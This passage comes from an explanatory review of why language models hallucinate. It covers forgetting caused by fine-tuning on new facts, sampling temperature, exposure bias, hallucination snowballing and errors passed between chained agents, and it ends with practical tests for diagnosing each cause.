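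Both fine-tuning versions train the model to name a country for a place it has never encountered, and both add the same number of facts, so simple forms of the guessing and capacity explanations predict similar damage from each. The interference explanation predicts the difference in damage, because the model represents "Bergadena" much as it represents a real city.

Two intermediate versions, which replaced one or two tokens of each realistic name with identifier tokens, provide further evidence. Kaplan and colleagues measured how closely the original model's internal representations of the invented names resembled those of real cities, then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts of each type.

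| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

To explain why similarity matters, they treat the model as a memory that links a vector k for each place to a vector u for its answer. When the model learns that a new place j has answer a, the score of any answer y for a stored place h changes by approximately

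η⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The first factor measures how strongly the update favors answer y, and the second measures how similar the two places are. If learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" by 1 for Bergadena, it raises that score by 0.7 for a city whose similarity to Bergadena is 0.7. After enough such updates, "Greece" can overtake "Italy" as the answer for Milan.

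The formula also implies that facts with a narrow lead over the alternatives should be forgotten first. As expected, accuracy in the two larger models fell by 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts and by 11 to 12 on HighlyKnown ones. But the formula predicts the amount of damage poorly. Based on the similarities in the table, a million random identifiers should do about as much harm as 400,000 realistic names, and they did far less. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts the order.

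This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation. It is weaker evidence against guessing, because a model could learn to guess only for names that look like real places, and that habit would also spread according to similarity.

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right. Their results therefore measure forgetting and don't test Schulman's claim about guessing on questions the model could never answer. The experiments by Kang and colleagues, which changed the answers to unfamiliar questions, are better evidence on that claim.

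### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues also tested a remedy called self-distillation. They fine-tuned the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy. They then trained it on all the data, with a penalty for moving its next-token probabilities away from the copy's. This reduced the drop in performance on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning. Penalizing changes to the parameters worked much less well, as did LoRA, which Kang and colleagues had used.

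If the model doesn't need to learn the new facts, developers can instead freeze part of it. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of the smallest model, it learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. To get the same protection in the larger models, they had to train only one component of those layers.

Both methods also helped on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. But the test had only 229 questions, and ordinary fine-tuning left the model just 2.6 points below its starting accuracy.

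### Attention to the name

Another explanation is that the model still has the fact but gives less attention to the name in the question. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned models on questions whose answer was always "USA" for countries, "soccer" for sports and "actor" for occupations. One fine-tuning set contained questions about well-known subjects, and the other contained questions about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock.

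On test questions with other answers, the model trained on well-known subjects got 44.5% right and the one trained on obscure subjects got 37.4%. Training on obscure subjects also led to less attention to the subject's name in Llama 2 7B. A model that ignores the name can still give an answer that fits the question type, such as "actor" when asked for an occupation.

Ghosal and colleagues proved that, in a simplified one-layer model, fine-tuning on weakly stored facts can shift attention from the name in a question to the other words. This happens because those words can be a better guide to the answer than the name when the model has stored the fact weakly. The shift affects every question of the same type. Fine-tuning on well-stored facts has the opposite effect. In their simulations, weakly stored facts harmed the model's answers even though pretraining had included every fact, so a fact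 doesn't have to be new to cause harm.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found the same link using invented biographies. They first taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B facts about some of the people, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, including birth year and university. When all the birth-year examples were new and the rest were known, the model's accuracy on birth years it had already learned was 25%, compared with 55% when all the examples were known. Even a small set of examples was very harmful if every fact of that type was new, but mixing in known facts of the same type reduced the harm. Ending the training with known examples, which made up 20% of the data, brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

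Reduced attention to the name can't be the whole explanation. Dang and colleagues penalized changes in the attention layers' output, which improved accuracy on a set of real-world questions even though attention to the names fell further. Kaplan and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen model forgot just as much when they froze its attention layers and trained only its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The forgetting therefore didn't depend on changing the attention layers' parameters, although attention could still have shifted because the frozen layers received different inputs.

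### Longer answers

Most of these experiments used one-line answers, while developers often fine-tune on much longer ones. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) used two sets of detailed human-written answers, LIMA and LFRQA. One LIMA answer cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a claim about brain cells, a reference that a model is unlikely to have learned. The researchers split the answers into separate claims, estimated how uncertain the model was about each, removed the most uncertain quarter, and had a language model rewrite the rest.

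After three epochs on the original LFRQA answers, about 50% of the claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies were true, compared with about 71% with the edited answers. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the share rose from 50% to 54%. Truthfulness improved in every combination of model and data tested, but Llama's answers became less informative, so part of the gain may come from making fewer risky claims. The harm appeared within three epochs, as it did for Dang and colleagues, so a short training run is not enough to rule it out.

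### Testing for damage from new facts

To test for this cause, developers can choose questions that the original model answers correctly with every prompt and that don't appear in the fine-tuning data, then ask them again after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model gets them wrong, the fine-tuning caused the errors. Questions that the original model never got right can't reveal this damage, so developers need the test for learned guessing for those.

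Developers can then check whether new facts are responsible. They can sort the fine-tuning examples with SliCK, or split longer answers into claims and score each one, as Wu and colleagues did. Using fewer than ten prompts in SliCK takes less computation but labels more known facts as Unknown. If accuracy on the old questions falls across saved versions of the model as it learns the Unknown examples, new facts are the likely cause. Retraining without those examples is a stronger test. If the errors persist, something else in the fine-tuning is responsible.

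The wrong answers may help identify the mechanism. Interference should tend to produce answers from new facts about similar names, such as "Greece" for Milan. A model that ignores the name should tend to give the same common answer to many questions of one type.

A company that fine-tunes a commercial model can run the before-and-after test without access to a base model, because it only needs the version it started from. The test measures the effects of the company's own fine-tuning, but not any damage from the vendor's.

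## Errors added while the answer is generated

A model can store the right fact, keep it through fine-tuning and still answer wrongly, because it generates the answer one token at a time. Decoding may pick an unlikely token by chance, and the model then continues from the existing text, including any mistakes it has made.

### Sampling

The model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ. Decoding turns the scores into probabilities, using the temperature T:

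pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a question has three candidate answers of one token each, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. A temperature of T raises each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares them, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, so the first answer's new probability is 0.36/0.46, or 78%.

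| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1.5 | 51.7% | 32.6% | 15.7% |

Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At a temperature of 1, setting k to 2 or p to 0.9 would remove the third answer.

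A model might assign probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three possible answers to a question. If the model is well calibrated, the most likely answer is right for 60% of such questions, so greedy decoding gets 60% of them right. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gets 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, of them right.

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured how random sampling affects factual errors when base models continue a given sentence. They counted a name as an error if it didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. In their largest model, with 530 billion parameters, 33.3% of names were errors under nucleus sampling and 20.9% under greedy decoding. They attribute the difference to sampling being equally random at every token, so the randomness that makes the wording livelier can also swap one name for another.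 But greedy decoding often produced repetitive text. One continuation about lung cancer repeated the same sentence about new diagnoses until it reached the length limit.

Newer tests have had mixed results. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) retested each model at various temperatures on questions it had already answered correctly. Accuracy fell as temperature rose in every model, and small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. The test left out questions the models had first got wrong, so it could not show any gains from sampling.

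*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge, and the share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 points in any of four models. Temperature also mattered little when the answers were in supplied documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that a temperature of 0 gave the best accuracy in 60% of 90 test configurations, but a model's accuracy rarely differed by more than 3 points between its best and worst temperatures, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models.

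Sampling can explain an occasional wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right, but it probably explains few of the errors that current models make on obscure facts. Lowering the temperature can't supply a missing fact, because it only redistributes probability among the answers the model has. It also can't correct outdated or false associations, as Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Epistemic Stability*. If the most probable answer is wrong, a low temperature makes the model repeat it more consistently. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, and at a temperature of 0 it would probably have repeated one of them.

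### Exposure bias

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, which may contain errors. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and it could make one error lead to others. In 2020, Wang and Sennrich linked it to hallucinations in machine translation, as *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) notes.

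Long answers contain more errors even without exposure bias. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Under exposure bias, the error rate per step should also rise after a mistake.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no stored facts. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an old error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

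The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free history, so the length of the text explains part of the decline. Larger models were just as vulnerable to earlier errors, but models that reasoned before each answer were not affected. The experiment is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, although the mismatch with training may not be the reason. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn to predict likely continuations, and that text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

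Models can also recover from an early error. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) describe asking GPT-3.5 whether 17077 is prime. It first answered "No", then worked through the steps and correctly concluded that the number is prime.

### Hallucination snowballing

Zhang and colleagues studied cases where a model makes a mistake and then makes further false claims that support it, even though it rejects those claims when asked about them separately. They call this hallucination snowballing.

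They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (the answer is always yes)
- whether a given US state ever had a senator who attended a given college (always no)
- whether a series of flights connects two cities, given a list of 12 one-way flights (always no)

A wrong answer to any of these questions requires a specific false claim, such as a factorization, a senator's name or a flight that doesn't exist.

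The questions are hard to answer in one token because transformers do a limited amount of computation for each token, while testing whether a number is prime or tracing a route takes a series of dependent steps. Theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal implies that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no transformer can solve large enough instances of these problems in a single step. That result doesn't cover the senator questions or show that numbers below 20,000 are large enough. GPT-4 began 95.7% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-3.5 began 98.4% that way, before writing out any of the steps.

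GPT-4 generated the claim that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. But 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a new session, GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether 13 is a factor of 9677.

Zhang and colleagues checked the false claims behind every wrong answer this way. The table gives the share of questions each model got wrong under greedy decoding and, in brackets, the share of those errors in which the model later rejected its own claim.

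| Model | Primes | Senators | Flights | Average rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68% (37%) | 31% (69%) | 82% (97%) | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 75% (93%) | 87% (74%) | 88% (94%) | 87% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 50% (87%) | 53% (97%) | 97% (97%) | 94% |

(For GPT-3.5 on senators, the printed counts of 98 out of 153 give 64%, not 69%.)

Zhang and colleagues didn't count an error as snowballing if the model stood by its claim when asked again. For example, GPT-4 named Willis Smith as a North Carolina senator who had attended Dartmouth and then confirmed this, although Smith never went there. That error looks more like the result of a missing or false fact.

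### Attempts to prevent snowballing

Changing the decoding settings made little difference. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.9, GPT-4's average error rate changed only from 83% to 82%, and it rejected a similar share of its own claims. The researchers argue that top-k and nucleus sampling can't help either, because narrowing the choice of tokens only makes an immediate "Yes" or "No" more likely.

Beam search seemed more promising because it keeps several partial answers at once and can drop one that started badly. With ten partial answers, LLaMA-2 made fewer errors on questions about prime numbers (35%, down from 50%) but more on questions about senators (73%, up from 53%). Its average error rate stayed at 67%.

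Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question worked much better for two of the models. The average error rate fell to 9% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4, but stayed at 67% for LLaMA-2. Snowballing still occurred within the reasoning. In one example, GPT-3.5 counted three flights leaving a city that had only two, then listed a nonexistent flight as the third.

The step-by-step prompt often failed on composite questions, which combined three numbers, three states or three pairs of cities. GPT-3.5 got 60% of these wrong and GPT-4 got 57% wrong. The models still often answered before reasoning, despite the instruction. This supports the view that the order matters, since reasoning can only prevent an early mistake if it comes before the answer.

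### Whether a leaning toward "No" inflates the figures

The correct reply to every question about a false claim was "No", so a model that says "No" to everything would reject all of its own false claims without recognizing any of them as false. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o and four open models lean toward "No". When he turned neutral questions about English legal texts into yes/no questions, all five gave the answer equivalent to "No" more often, and most did so even when the wording reversed what "No" meant. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found this bias strongest when the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

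In a partial control, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to Zhang and colleagues' 500 primes and found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a similar test, using composites with no factors below 30. Each version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave mostly the same answer whether or not the number was prime. The March version of GPT-4 tended to answer "prime", and the June version "composite".

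These tests cover the first question, whether a number is prime, but not the later check of each factor. They suggest that many wrong answers about primes came from a tendency to give the same answer whatever the number, rather than from a failed calculation. The made-up factorizations are still false claims that support a wrong answer, but a "No" when the model is later asked about a factor is weak evidence that it could tell they were false. This caveat matters most for a March 2024 rerun, in which GPT-4 called 99% of the primes composite and rejected 97% of its own factorizations.

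The senator and flight results are harder to explain this way, because the model's first mistake was to say "Yes". Some replies also gave more information than "No". For example, GPT-4 had claimed that Senator John P. Hale attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately, it named Bowdoin College and confirmed that Hale had represented New Hampshire. GPT-3.5 accepted most of its false factorizations, so it did not generally lean toward "No".

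Zhang and colleagues report no test with true factors or real flights, so the size of any inflation is unknown. Such a test could check whether a model that rejects 13 as a factor of 9677 correctly accepts it as a factor of 9685.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, avoid part of this problem by asking the model to answer a question correctly, not just to reject a claim. They had a larger model find the false step in the reasoning of two small Qwen3 models and rewrite it as a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with an error, the small model got a fact wrong in its reasoning but right when asked about it separately. With a different judge, the share for one model was about 59%. The test problems came from a mathematics dataset, so many of these "facts" may have been calculations.

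### Models that reason before answering

Zhang and colleagues suspected that models defend their mistakes partly because published text rarely shows its author making an error and correcting it. They proposed fine-tuning models on examples of such corrections. Many newer models are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, so they can calculate first and revise.

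This helps when the model can redo the work, as the running-total experiment shows, but it is less reliable when the model has nothing to check its guess against. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and expressed more confidence. With longer reasoning, wrong answers tended to appear earlier and recur more often.

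A model may also keep a wrong belief after finding the right solution. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined the reasoning of open models on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. In 58 attempts, the model started from a wrong belief but later worked out all or most of the correct solution. It still kept the wrong belief in 36 attempts, and in 86% of those it described something that wasn't in the screenshot. All of these attempts already contained a mistake, so they don't show how often reasoning prevents one.

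*PHRBench* (2026) tested models with false statements that came from the prompt instead of the model. It added either true or false background to 460 science and programming questions and gave them to 18 models. False background lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and by 16.9 points for GPT-5.2. Models rarely both corrected the false statement and answered correctly. Larger models corrected it more often, but in several families they also lost more accuracy. GPT-5.2's responses averaged only about 45 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about long reasoning.

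Reasoning seems to have reduced snowballing that starts with an immediate "Yes" or "No", but it doesn't seem to have stopped models from defending bad guesses. Researchers disagree about whether it lowers hallucination overall. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports some evidence that combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reduces hallucinations, while using only one of them tends to increase them.

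### Errors passed between agents

Developers also build systems in which several models work in sequence, each with its own task, so an error in one model's output becomes part of the next model's prompt. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors at the first stage of a chain of four agents that analyzed company finances. A wrong figure went into a calculation, then a written account and finally an edited conclusion.

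GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last, and 23.7% reached the final text undetected. Compared with no checking, checking only at the end reduced the share of surviving errors by 2.3 points, to 58.4%. Checking at each handoff with the same tools reduced it to 16.2%.

This problem differs from the one Zhang and colleagues studied because the experimenters planted the errors and the later agents had no earlier answer of their own to stay consistent with. The errors became harder to find because each stage replaced the original figure with something derived from it. The experiment covers a single chain in one field, but it is a good reason to check figures before another model uses them.

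### Testing for a decoding cause

The first test is to ask the same question in at least ten new sessions, at the temperature that produced the error, and once more with greedy decoding if the model allows it. If most answers are right, the original error probably came from sampling, and a lower temperature or a majority vote should help. If the wrong answers vary, the fact is more likely to be missing from the model. Raising the temperature to get more variety is unnecessary. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compared five settings from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher ones made answers more varied but did not consistently make hallucinations easier to detect.

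When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the cause could be a false stored fact or snowballing, which higher temperatures barely reduced. To tell which, a tester can open a new session that doesn't mention the original answer and ask about each claim the model made to support it. Open questions such as "Which college did John P. Hale attend?" are better than yes/no questions such as "Did he attend the University of Pennsylvania?" If only yes/no questions will do, the test needs a similar number of true claims. Snowballing is the likely cause if the model rejects the false claims and accepts the true ones. If it repeats a false claim, the cause is probably in its training.

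Another check is to repeat the original question, asking for the reasoning before the answer. If that fixes the error, the model had probably answered too early. With an open model, one can also write the first word of the answer, "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, and let the model continue. If it invents support for whichever word it was given, the early answer is causing the false claims.
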